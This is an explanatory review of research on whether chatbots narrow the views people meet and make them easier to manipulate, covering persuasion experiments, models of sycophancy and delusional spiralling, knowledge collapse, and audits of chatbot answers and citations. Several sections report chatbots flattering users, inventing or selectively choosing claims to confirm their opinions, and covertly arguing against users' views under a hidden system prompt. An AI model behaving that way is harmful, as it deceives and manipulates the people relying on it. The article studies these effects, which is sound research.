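# How Language Models Affect the Range of Views People Meet and the Manipulation They Face

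## The two questions and the terms they need

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Abdulhai, White and colleagues note in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) that more than a billion people use these models every week. People ask them about politics, health and money as well as homework and code. Researchers have asked whether this use widens or narrows the range of views people meet, and whether it makes them more or less open to manipulation. The published answers often seem to conflict. Some of the conflict is real, but some of it arises because studies use the same term for different things.

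A person's viewpoint exposure is the range of differing positions and arguments they actually meet on a question, whether or not they accept any of them. For someone who asks a chatbot whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment, that range could include both sides of a continuing dispute among economists. *The effect of minimum wages on employment* (2025) lists Neumark and Nizalova among those who found harm to employment, and Cengiz and colleagues among more recent critics of that finding. The range could also include arguments about poverty, fairness and local conditions. For example, the instructions for a persuasive chatbot in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) include the arguments that a $15 minimum would help lift workers out of poverty, that large corporations can afford it, that small businesses run on much thinner margins,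 and that one national figure ignores regional differences.

### Four things that studies call diversity

A researcher can start by counting how many of the available positions an answer contains. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) did roughly this with 60 questions, eight models and a US-representative sample of 1,208 people. An answer that covers all the viewpoints people hold on a question gets the maximum score of 1. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41.

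What a person reads can differ from what the screen shows, since they may stop after the first paragraph or go on to open a cited article. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, ran an experiment with 37,561 readers of The Washington Post, some of whom saw an AI answer above the ordinary search results. When the researchers counted only the articles that people opened, they found no significant difference in how widely each reader's attention spread across topics. When they also counted the AI answers on the screen, the effective number of topics per reader (a measure of that spread) rose from 4.58 to 5.55. The increase therefore depends on assuming that people read the answers they were shown. It is also an increase in topics, and someone who reads about more topics can still meet only one side of each.

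Beliefs are a third thing, and they don't follow automatically from what an answer contains. The psychologist Oleg Urminsky, in Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), describes asking ChatGPT about the health benefits of caffeine and getting about three paragraphs of benefits, then a caveat about drinking too much. The answer included both sides, but the caveat did little to people's beliefs. A thoroughly one-sided conversation can change beliefs a good deal. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) had four chatbots argue against a $15 federal minimum wage, and opposition was about 14 percentage points higher than in a placebo group. We can't tell from that number alone whether opinion became more or less varied. The same shift would add disagreement in a town where nearly everyone favours the rise,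 but reduce it in a town where most people already oppose it.

The fourth measurement is the variety of views across a whole population. Most of the evidence comes from writing and creative work. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports an experiment in which 100 people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. Extensive chatbot use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral. However, the heavy users had chosen to rely on the model, so some of the difference may reflect who they were. An essay also may not match its writer's opinion. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that an AI agent improved each person's work, but the collection of work grew more alike as more people adopted the same agent.

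These quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose 50 people have only heard that minimum wages destroy jobs, and another 50 have only heard that they don't. All 100 ask the same chatbot and get the same balanced answer, so each person has now met two positions instead of one. If they all then settle on "it depends on the size of the rise", the population has gone from two opinions to one. Something similar happened in the Washington Post experiment, where each reader's range of topics widened and readers' topics also came to overlap more.

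Recommendation algorithms, which choose what to put in a feed, have produced a milder version of this. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) describes earlier research in which such algorithms made users more similar to one another without much narrowing what any one user saw. The worry about everyone consulting the same few chatbots is nearly the opposite of the popular worry about personalised feeds, which is that people will drift apart into separate worlds.

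### How a chatbot's answer takes shape

A language model learns from text containing far more positions than any one person has read, so it can raise arguments its user has never heard. But it answers by predicting text, so the wording of a question pulls the answer towards what usually follows such wording. In Urminsky's example, a person wants to open a tea shop. Asking whether it is a good idea draws on different internet text from asking for five reasons it would use up their retirement savings. Similarly, "Why does the minimum wage kill jobs?" pulls the answer towards text that assumes it does.

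Developers then put the model through post-training, which shapes how it behaves in conversation. Commonly, people compare answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) gives the example that if 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, a model trained on the average preference will answer directly. Gârbacea argues that minority viewpoints are neglected in the same way. Raters may also reward agreement, which encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user beyond what the evidence warrants. Developers could instead reward answers that set out several sides.

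The organisation that runs a chatbot usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The organisation can use it to instruct the model to present both sides of every policy question or only one. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) used a system prompt that users never saw to make an otherwise ordinary assistant argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.

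Many chatbots also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents when a user asks a question and answer from them, often with citations. Retrieval can bring in a recent study or a minority position that the model would not have produced on its own, but it can also return five articles that all take the same position. Urminsky found that Microsoft's Bing, an early search engine with AI built in, sometimes rewrote a slanted question before searching, so that "Why is nuclear energy dangerous?" became a question about risks and benefits. On the topics where it did this, the one-sided effect of the original wording disappeared. Even with a good mix of sources, the summary can be a problem. Lee and colleagues warn that it may drop qualifications or obscure disagreement.

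Personalisation means adapting a system's answers to a particular user, based on stored conversations, a profile or traits the user has stated. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that answers covered fewer viewpoints once the model knew what the user believed. Gârbacea accepts that filter bubbles are a risk but still favours personalisation, because a model that serves an average user serves minorities badly. Averaging users' preferences also pushes everyone towards the same answer.

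### What earlier research found about filter bubbles

The terms for this second kind of narrowing come from research on search engines and social media. Selective exposure is people's tendency to seek information that fits what they already believe. A filter bubble is a narrowed range of information produced by a system that selects content for the user; the activist Eli Pariser coined the phrase in 2011. An echo chamber is a setting in which a person mostly hears their own opinions repeated back, whatever the cause. Someone who follows only business groups on social media is practising selective exposure and may create an echo chamber. If their feed stops showing them posts from trade unions because they never click on them, they are in a filter bubble.

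Filter bubbles turned out weaker than many people had feared. *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a 2022 literature review from the Reuters Institute, estimated that between 6% and 8% of the British public were in politically partisan online news echo chambers. In one seven-country survey it covers, the United States was the only country above 10%, and in every country more people used no online news than were in an echo chamber. Search engines and social media generally led people to slightly more varied news, partly because people started with so little variety. The median person in the UK used one online news source a week, so a search result from an unfamiliar outlet or an article they came across by chance added to the range. Echo chambers resulted more from the choices of a small, highly partisan minority than from search engines or social media.

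By contrast, *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) holds that Pariser's thesis "has held up well empirically", and cites evidence that recommendation algorithms reduce the variety of content over time and that Facebook's ranking contributes to ideological sameness. The Reuters Institute review discusses the same Facebook study but objects that data from one platform can't show what else people read, watch or hear. Both can be right, because a person's feed can narrow without narrowing their whole information diet. Viewpoint exposure depends on the whole diet, and the evidence on that favours the review.

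That reassurance does not automatically apply to chatbots. The older systems returned lists of links, and much of the benefit came from people stumbling on unfamiliar sources. A chatbot writes a single answer, and if it leaves out an argument, there may be no link nearby where the reader could find it.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is any attempt, honest or not, to change a belief, attitude or action through communication. Most people don't object to a chatbot that changes someone's mind about the minimum wage with good evidence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, call this rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, is open about its goal, and leaves the person free to think it over. They treat manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion, the part that bypasses or wears down a person's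 capacity to reason.

Philosophers have had trouble saying exactly where that part begins. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in a version revised in 2026, goes through the main proposals, and each one runs into awkward cases:

- Deception. Iago manipulates Othello by planting false beliefs. But a teenager who nags for a new phone deceives nobody, and many people would still call nagging manipulative.
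- Bypassing reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest example, if it worked as advertised. Taken that literally, the test excludes guilt trips and most other everyday tactics. If it covers every non-rational influence instead, dressing up for a job interview becomes manipulation.
- Exploiting weakness. Joel Rudinow's definition combines deception with playing on a supposed weakness in the target, which lets in pressure and emotional blackmail. Critics ask what the two halves have in common.
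- Hidden influence or hidden intent. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Others look for a concealed aim. The nagging teenager is a problem for both versions.

A workable definition, drawn from several of these accounts, is that manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people, bypassing their reasoning, or exploiting weaknesses in it. This leaves borderline cases, and Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no sharp boundary.

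The requirement that manipulation be intentional is particularly hard to apply to chatbots. Training a model on its users' approval may be enough to make it flatter them, even if nobody tells it to. The encyclopedia discusses an algorithm that tries out different designs and keeps whatever makes people stay longer. Such an algorithm could easily end up with tactics that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. One response is to drop the requirement of intent, and another is to say that such a system only does something resembling manipulation. Michael Klenk's account partly avoids this choice by treating manipulation as influence that shows no concern for whether it gives people real reasons. A system that optimises for approval alone could fit that description.

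A true but one-sided answer is a hard case on almost any of these accounts. Suppose the chatbot accurately summarises three studies that found job losses and never mentions the work that disputes them. The person may well conclude, wrongly, that economists agree. If they have no easy way to notice the gap, the influence is also hidden in Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's sense. According to the encyclopedia, selecting which true information to present might be manipulative, but the entry doesn't settle when. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, the control group read information cards that favoured one option. Slanted selection was therefore part of the baseline, and the experiments measured what a conversation with the model added to it. The one-sided answer narrows viewpoint exposure in any case. Whether it also manipulates depends on things the text alone can't show, such as whether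 an operator ordered the omission or the user's own wording produced it.

Akbulut and colleagues measure propensity, how often a model uses manipulative techniques, separately from efficacy, how far people's beliefs or actions change as a result. In their experiments, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. The law may use a different test, as in the EU's AI Act, which bans manipulative techniques only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

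### How studies report the size of an effect

Experiments measure opinion on different scales, so researchers often express a change in standard deviations (SD), which measure how spread out people's answers are. If people rate a minimum wage rise on a scale from 1 to 5 and the standard deviation of their answers is 1.4 points, an average shift of 0.28 points is an effect of 0.2 SD. That could mean that everyone moved slightly or that a few people moved a lot.

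A treatment doesn't always reach everyone assigned to it. Suppose researchers assign 100 people to a chatbot that argues against the rise whenever the subject comes up, and it comes up for only 50 of them. Those 50 move by 0.2 SD and the other 50 don't move, so the average across all 100 is 0.1 SD. This is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being assigned to a treatment, including on people it never reached. Dividing it by the share of people reached gives the 0.2 SD effect on those who had the conversation, provided that assignment had no effect on those who didn't.

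The basic-income experiment by Velez and colleagues shows how much this matters. Over eight weeks, assignment to the covertly persuasive chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 SD. It raised the share of people who had at least one conversation containing the persuasive argument by 51 percentage points, so the estimated effect on those it reached is about twice as large, 0.068 SD. Among other participants in the same study, a single openly persuasive conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD. The effect on support for a $1,500 monthly payment was about 1 percentage point over the eight weeks and 21 points for the single conversation. A company that gave all its users such a chatbot would get something like the 0.034 SD effect, since the 0.36 SD applies to people who are already hearing the argument.

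## Theoretical models of how a chatbot could narrow or distort belief

A theoretical model derives consequences from assumptions about a user and a chatbot. It can show that even a careful reasoner could be harmed, and which assumption the harm depends on. Estimating how often the harm happens requires data.

### What five supporting arguments are worth

Suppose a user is 60% sure that a higher minimum wage would eliminate jobs in their town. They tell a chatbot so, and it gives them five supporting arguments. If the user is a Bayesian reasoner, meaning they revise beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, they weigh each argument by how much more likely they would be to hear it if the view were true than if it were false. Suppose each argument is 1.5 times as likely to be heard if the view is true. The user starts with odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, and each argument multiplies those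 odds by 1.5. After five arguments the odds are 1.5 × 1.5⁵, or about 11.4 to 1, so the user is about 92% sure.

Now suppose a second user knows that the assistant would have found five equally good arguments for whatever view they stated. They would have heard supporting arguments whether or not the view was true, so each one multiplies the odds by 1 and their confidence stays at 60%. Both users read the same words, but they end up 32 points apart because they hold different beliefs about how the assistant picked its arguments.

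Many people are probably somewhere in between. Suppose a user thinks the assistant automatically backs their view half the time and picks arguments impartially the other half. An impartial pick supports the view 60% of the time if it is true and 40% if it is false. Each supporting argument then multiplies the odds that the view is true by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and five of them raise the user's confidence to about 75%.

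### Rising confidence without progress

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, model a trusting user who has seen a little evidence, picks a hypothesis that fits it, and tells the chatbot. An impartial chatbot would ignore the hypothesis and return examples of how the world works. With enough of these examples, the user comes to believe the truth, provided it is among the possibilities they are considering. A sycophantic chatbot returns examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were right, and the user mistakes them for ordinary evidence.

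The proof concerns average belief across many such users. Bayes' rule scales a user's belief in a hypothesis by the probability of an example under that hypothesis, divided by the overall probability the user gave to seeing that example. A chatbot that bases its examples on users' hypotheses produces each example with exactly that overall probability. The two overall probabilities cancel in the average, so average belief is the same after the conversation as before it.

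Individual users who start with the same moderate opinion can still move to opposite extremes. Suppose 100 users are each 60% sure that jobs would go. In every round, each user voices one view or the other, with a probability that matches their current confidence, and the chatbot backs whichever view they voice. After enough rounds, about 60 users are nearly certain that jobs would go and about 40 are nearly certain that they wouldn't. The average is still 60%, and nobody has learned anything about the town's employers.

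Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 online participants with a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 2-4-6 task. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers are even. People tend to guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by 2". Over three rounds they stated a guess, rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right, and got a new sequence from a chatbot running GPT-5.1. The researchers gave the chatbot different instructions in each of five groups:

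- When it presented random even-number sequences that ignored the guess, 29.5% of participants found the rule, and confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points.
- When it chose sequences that contradicted the guess, 14.1% found the rule and confidence fell by 20.6 points.
- When it praised participants but had no instructions about which sequences to pick, 11.8% found the rule.
- When it chose sequences that fitted the guess, 8.4% found the rule and confidence rose by 9.5 points.
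- With its default behaviour, 5.9% found the rule and confidence rose by 5.4 points.

In an exploratory comparison, unbiased examples produced five times as many discoveries as the default chatbot. More people dropped out of the random group (16.1% gave no final confidence rating, against 1.8% in the group whose guesses the chatbot confirmed), but the random group would still be far ahead if all its dropouts were counted as failures. In the planned comparisons of discovery rates, the difference between confirming and contradicting a guess was not statistically significant, and the default chatbot did significantly worse than the contradicting one only on a one-sided test. The results for confidence were much stronger.

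The chatbot didn't need to say anything false, since a sequence can fit both a narrow guess and the real rule. However, few people have settled views about number sequences or would expect a chatbot to flatter them about one. The experiment varied how the chatbot chose its examples but not what participants expected of it, so it tests how trusting users respond and can't show how many people are that trusting.

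The model predicts that users will become more confident, whether they started out right or wrong, but not more accurate. If people's beliefs became more accurate on average after they used an ordinary, agreeable chatbot, the model would be wrong about that chatbot.

### Delusional spiralling

In a long conversation, what the user says next depends on what the chatbot has just said. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled that loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. They were responding to cases in which people became dangerously sure of outlandish beliefs after extended chatbot use. One project counted almost 300 such cases.

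Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who starts out 50% sure that, say, vaccines are safe. In each round the user voices an opinion, usually the one they currently favour. The chatbot sees two new pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. Some fraction of the time it replies sycophantically, with whatever claim would most strengthen the opinion the user just voiced, even if it must invent that claim. Otherwise it reports one of the two pieces at random. The user then updates their belief. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood.

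With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened to a trusting user. It happened significantly more often when just one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half of all conversations when every reply was sycophantic. In that last case, the replies contained no information about vaccines, and the opinion the user happened to voice first determined what they ended up believing. A comparison chatbot that made up claims at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled users, but less often than the sycophantic one at every rate above zero. False claims therefore explain only part of the harm, and agreeing with the user adds to it.

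Chandra and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first was to restrict the chatbot to true statements. If a new study finds no link between vaccines and autism, and one child has a severe allergic reaction, a sycophantic chatbot can still tell a worried user only about the child. Spirals became rarer but still increased with sycophancy. The second remedy was to warn the user, who then estimated the chatbot's sycophancy while working out the truth about vaccines. This cut the rate of spirals sharply, but warned users still spiralled significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic. Above 50%, the flattery became easy to spot and the rate fell. Selected truths misled warned users more than inventions did, probably because selection is harder to detect.

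This is consistent with the earlier example, in which a user who knew about the bias stayed at 60%, because that user was certain that the assistant would always take their side. A warned user has to guess how sycophantic the chatbot is, so an unlucky run of flattering replies can look like honest evidence. Probability theory limits how often this can happen. If a user starts at 50% and has the right picture of how the chatbot might behave, they can reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they consider possible. On average, the warned users in the simulation moved towards the truth or stayed near 50%, but even rare bad outcomes can affect many people when a product has a billion users.

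The model predicts that if two chatbots are wrong equally often, but only one follows the user's opinion, that one will produce more false certainty. An experiment comparing two such chatbots could refute the model. The model also predicts that moderate sycophancy is worse than extreme sycophancy for people who have been warned.

### Users who expect flattery

Regular users may not need a warning about flattery if they already expect it. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) model users who expect a certain amount of flattery and discount it. Two users lean in opposite directions on a question with a numerical answer. The chatbot has its own imperfect estimate of the answer and shifts it towards each user's side. Each user subtracts the shift they expect and combines the result with their own opinion.

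Suppose one user puts the answer at +10 and another at −10. The chatbot estimates +2 but usually shifts its answer 4 points toward the user's view, so it tells the first user +6 and the second −2. Both users know about the shift, correct for it and recover the +2. If they give that estimate as much weight as their own opinion, they move to +6 and −4, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 to 10. A usual shift of 8 would give the same result, because both users would correct for 8 instead.

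What matters is the part of the shift that users don't expect. In general,

change in the gap = w × (2 × unexpected shift − original gap),

where w is the weight users give to the advice, one half in this example. If the shift rises from 4 to 9 and users still subtract only 4, the gap shrinks to 15 instead of 10. Naive users who subtract nothing from the usual shift of 4 end up 14 apart. To push the two users further apart than they began, the unexpected shift would have to be more than half the original gap.

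Two assumptions make this model more optimistic than the others. The first is that the chatbot knows something the user doesn't. In Batista and Griffiths' model, the sycophantic replies only echo the user's hypothesis, so a user who discounts them is protected but learns nothing. I expect this assumption to hold better for a question about tax rules than for a user's private theory of physics. The second assumption is that users can subtract the bias. But someone who suspects a chatbot of leaving out facts can't work out which facts are missing.

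They use the model to explain their own experiment, in which a measurably sycophantic chatbot brought opposing users' choices closer together, so it needs testing on other data. Its most distinctive prediction is that extra sycophancy does harm only until people get used to it. If users spent weeks with a more flattering chatbot and the harm didn't fade, the model would be wrong.

### Knowledge collapse

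A chatbot could leave each user better informed and still narrow what a whole society knows. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, together with a growing sense that other information isn't worth looking for.

Peterson's simulation represents knowledge of a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. Each of 25 simulated people repeatedly chooses whether to buy a sample from the whole curve at full price, buy an AI sample only from the middle at a discount, or buy nothing. The first option is like reading a book, and the second is like reading a two-paragraph summary of it. The latest 100 samples make up public knowledge. People earn more for samples that bring public knowledge closer to the truth, so they have a reason to seek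 out neglected ideas.

In the default version of Peterson's model, AI samples include nothing more than 0.75 standard deviations from the mean. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that current public knowledge covers everything there is to know. Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). After nine generations, the distance was 0.09 when AI samples cost as much as full ones, 0.22 when they were 20% cheaper and 0.40 when they were half price. Peterson describes public knowledge as 2.3 or 3.2 times further from the truth, but 0.40 is more than four times 0.09.

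The result depends heavily on the settings. Narrowing was minimal when AI samples extended to two standard deviations from the mean, and it was milder when people quickly noticed the value of rare ideas. Without new generations, the tails thinned but the loss didn't keep growing. A "generation" can also stand for a chain of AI systems, such as an AI summary of an AI-written article that drew on AI-edited encyclopedia pages.

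People can also pass on the narrowing. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes the article themselves. The article adds the model's list to what others will read, even though an AI-text detector would find nothing. Checking can interrupt this process. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues of a population that can learn from an AI system. Easy copying left the population better off only when people could learn for themselves after a copied answer failed.

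Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, raise a similar worry for a different reason. When people work something out for themselves, they also add a little to what their community knows. AI advice tailored to their situation saves them the effort, and the community loses the contribution. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) considers the risk real but objects that the result depends on how much people reduce their effort, which the first paper doesn't measure. It also argues that it is increasingly hard to assume AI can't create general knowledge itself.

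Audits can measure whether chatbots give similar answers, but similarity at one moment is only part of knowledge collapse. The theory predicts that people will find and use fewer rare sources and positions over time, with the steepest decline where AI saves the most effort. If the range of sources and positions people use held steady through years of heavy AI use, the prediction would be wrong.

### Messages that arrive and people who accept them

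The models of individual users assume that the conversation takes place, which in politics is often the harder part. The political scientist John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) divides opinion change into two steps. A person first has to receive a message, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at recognising which ones conflict with their values, and so at rejecting them.

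The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance of receiving it times the chance of accepting it once received. Suppose an inattentive person has a 10% chance of receiving a message that conflicts with their views and an 80% chance of then accepting it. For a moderately attentive person both figures are 50%, and for a very attentive one they are 90% and 10%. The overall chances are 8%, 25% and 9%, so the moderately attentive person is the most likely to be persuaded.

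Chatbots could affect both reception and acceptance. Campaigns have difficulty getting strangers to talk to their chatbots. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 8,253 people saw an advert offering $1 for a conversation, and only 73 conversations reached a second message from the user. A chatbot that people already consult has less of this problem and can reach people who ignore political news, but only if they raise the subject. As for acceptance, people often resist a claim because they recognise which party it comes from. A chatbot's answer usually has no party label, so Zaller's model implies that even attentive people might accept an argument from it that they would reject from a politician.

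Zaller's account holds that, among people who receive an uncongenial message, the politically aware resist it more. This is the claim that data could most easily refute. Dobrzynska and Blais (2005), in *The RAS Model*, tested it with a survey of 3,609 voters during Canada's 1988 election, which centred on a free trade agreement with the United States. Awareness predicted reception, as 65% of the most aware third knew where the parties stood, against 30% of the least aware third. But among those who knew, awareness did not strengthen the link between people's values and their opinion of the agreement. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that chatbots were no less persuasive among people who followed a wider range of news. News variety is only a rough measure of political awareness, but neither result supports Zaller's account of who resists.

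The division into two steps doesn't depend on that account, since a message can't persuade someone who never receives it. Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, still considers the core model sound but accepts that the book overstated how much of public opinion it explains. He changed his mind partly because party supporters adopt their leaders' positions in surveys but give those positions little weight when they vote. A chatbot may likewise change a person's survey answer without changing their vote.

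## Audits of what chatbots say and cite

Peterson's simulation assumes that AI leaves out rare ideas, and the models of delusional spiralling assume that it often sides with the user. Researchers can check assumptions like these with an audit, in which they send a chatbot a fixed set of prompts and measure the answers, without human participants. They can change one detail of a prompt at a time, such as the user's politics, and see whether the answer changes. They usually send each question many times or in many wordings, because a chatbot rarely gives exactly the same answer twice.

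### Counting claims

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used an audit to measure epistemic diversity, meaning the variety of claims about the world that a model produces. Their study, led from the University of Copenhagen, covered 27 systems from four families: OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The 155 topics included democracy, nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. The researchers put each topic into 200 prompt templates, such as a request for an essay about it, and got 1.7 million answers. They then measured variety in three steps:

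1. A language model split each answer into separate claims, working through it three sentences at a time. This produced about 70 million claims.
2. A second program grouped claims that meant the same thing, which it took to be the case when each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall fell" belong together. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" says more than either, so it would count as a different claim.
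3. The researchers calculated the Hill-Shannon index, which ecologists use to measure the diversity of species. It converts the share of each group into an effective number of equally common claims.

If *p* is the share of a group, the index is

D = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*).

Suppose a chatbot makes only three claims about the minimum wage. It says 70% of the time that a rise destroys jobs, 20% of the time that it reduces poverty, and 10% of the time that the effect depends on the region. The index is then exp(0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23) = exp(0.80), or about 2.2. If the chatbot made each claim equally often, the index would be 3. Counting the claims would give 3 in both cases and wouldn't show that one claim dominates in the first.

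Rare claims keep turning up as a sample grows, so equal-sized samples would make a varied system look less varied than it is. Wright and colleagues therefore estimated how much of each system's range of claims its sample had captured. The estimate depends mainly on claims that appear only once. If 20 out of 100 claims appear only once, there is roughly an 80% chance that the system's next claim is already in the sample. They then cut the samples down to the coverage of the least complete one.

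GPT-5 had the highest diversity score of any model, 2,621. A very basic Google search, the top 40 pages for the name of the topic, scored 3,110, so GPT-5 was about 16% less diverse than search. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the samples from the models. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), gives the drop as 18.7%, but that is how much more diverse search was than GPT-5.

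Newer models produced more varied claims than older ones in every family except Qwen, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the largest gains in a single generation. This trend counts against the most pessimistic version of knowledge collapse, because Peterson's simulated AI is just as narrow in every generation.

Retrieval also raised the scores, from an average of about 940 when models answered from training alone to about 660 more when they could draw on search results. The benefit was larger for topics from the United States and a few other countries, probably because the researchers ran their searches from the US and found more varied pages about those places. Wright and colleagues also compared answers on eight countries with Wikipedia. For five of them, the answers reflected the English-language pages significantly more than the local-language ones, and for none was the reverse true. Someone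 who asks in English about another country's history will tend to get the version written by English speakers.

More surprisingly, small models produced more diverse claims than large ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. Some of the small models' lead may also come from mistakes, because the index counts invented claims the same as true ones.

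The index also doesn't directly measure the range of viewpoints people meet. A model could make a thousand different claims about nuclear weapons, all dates, treaties and warhead counts, without giving an argument for disarmament. The scores pool the answers to 200 prompts, but few people ask about democracy in 200 ways or read 40 web pages about it. The comparison with search is therefore much better evidence of the range of claims a large population could come across than of what one person sees after one question.

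### Answers that depend on who is asking

In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five early chatbots 333 opinionated statements adapted from tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism. On average, the chatbots were three times as likely to agree with a statement as to disagree, and the ratio ranged from 1.63 to 6.22 across the five.

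Agreement isn't always sycophancy, since a chatbot might agree with a statement whoever makes it. In this set, 199 statements supported the cause they discussed and 134 opposed it. A chatbot that always supported the cause would agree about 1.5 times as often as it disagreed, whatever the user's views. That could nearly account for the lowest of the five ratios, but not for the average. The models are very old (the most famous was GPT-3.5), so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

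A chatbot can also infer a user's politics from earlier conversations. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, created two user personas to test ChatGPT, which was running GPT-4o. One opposed abortion and diversity programmes, put gun rights before gun control, and was worried about vaccination. The other held the opposite views. Neither mentioned a party. The researchers told ChatGPT each persona's views through its memory or custom instructions, then asked it eight questions on other subjects in new chats.

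The model mentioned the economy and local matters more often to the conservative persona, and democracy and global matters more often to the liberal one. Its answers to an account with no stated views were closest in wording to those for the liberal persona with custom instructions. With only eight questions and one model, some of these differences are hard to separate from ordinary variation between answers. The results still illustrate how personalisation can change emphasis, since two users could each read a reasonable answer to the same question and come away with different ideas of what was at stake.

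Memory can have this effect outside politics too. In *MemBubble*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026) built 1,000 test cases from real conversations in which users had revealed a preference, such as using Python for a certain kind of cloud program. They mixed each conversation with unrelated ones, then asked the model for something from the same category in a different situation, such as a programming language for a phone game. Each question had several good answers, so the model didn't have to follow the old preference.

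Six models answered each question ten times, and another model grouped answers that would be equally useful to the user. All ten answers fell into one group for about 6% of questions without memory and about 34% with a memory system. Entropy, from which the Hill-Shannon index is calculated, fell by an average of 34.1%. The largest drop was for GPT-6-Sol with a memory system called mem0, from 1.46 to 0.67 bits, which is equivalent to going from about 2.8 equally common answers to 1.6.

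Tan and colleagues also gave the models the entire conversation history. It contained the same preference, yet the answers were on average about as varied as with no history. The answers narrowed when a memory system picked out a few relevant items and gave those to the model. Consistent with this, the loss of variety generally shrank when the history contained more unrelated conversations.

Users couldn't easily undo the effect. Asking for diverse answers did little. Rewording the question in ten ways produced more variety both with and without memory, so the gap between the two remained. Increasing the randomness of the model's word choices didn't close the gap either.

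The 34% figure comes only from questions that had drawn varied answers in a preliminary test, so they had plenty of variety to lose. The largest groups of questions were about science and technology or art and literature, where only some narrowing matters for public debate. Users may also want narrower answers. A vegetarian, for example, doesn't need steak suggestions. But the same mechanism would also narrow the answers given to someone who once complained about immigration and later asks for interesting local news.

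### Which sources AI search cites

When a chatbot searches the web, its choice of sources affects which positions it can report. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) examined more than 366,000 citations in answers from 12 models. The questions came from people comparing AI search tools between March and May 2025, rather than from an auditor's fixed set of prompts. About 9% of the citations went to news outlets.

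| Provider | Share of news citations going to its top 20 outlets | Left-leaning outlets | Right-leaning outlets | High-quality outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 67.3% | 14.5% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 31.9% | 26.3% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 28.5% | 23.6% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

Reuters received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press another 12.2%. Yang describes the overall pattern as a pronounced liberal bias. Right-leaning outlets were very rare, but roughly three quarters or more of each provider's news citations went to centrist outlets, and earlier audits had found a similar lean in ordinary search engines.

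The measure of political leaning depends on whether registered Democrats or Republicans in the US share an outlet's links on Twitter. By that standard, the Russian business site RBC, the Chinese portal Sina and France's *Le Monde* are all left-leaning, so some of the apparent lean may reflect which Americans read foreign news. We also can't tell from a citation to a centrist outlet which side's arguments the chatbot took from it, because a single Reuters article can contain both.

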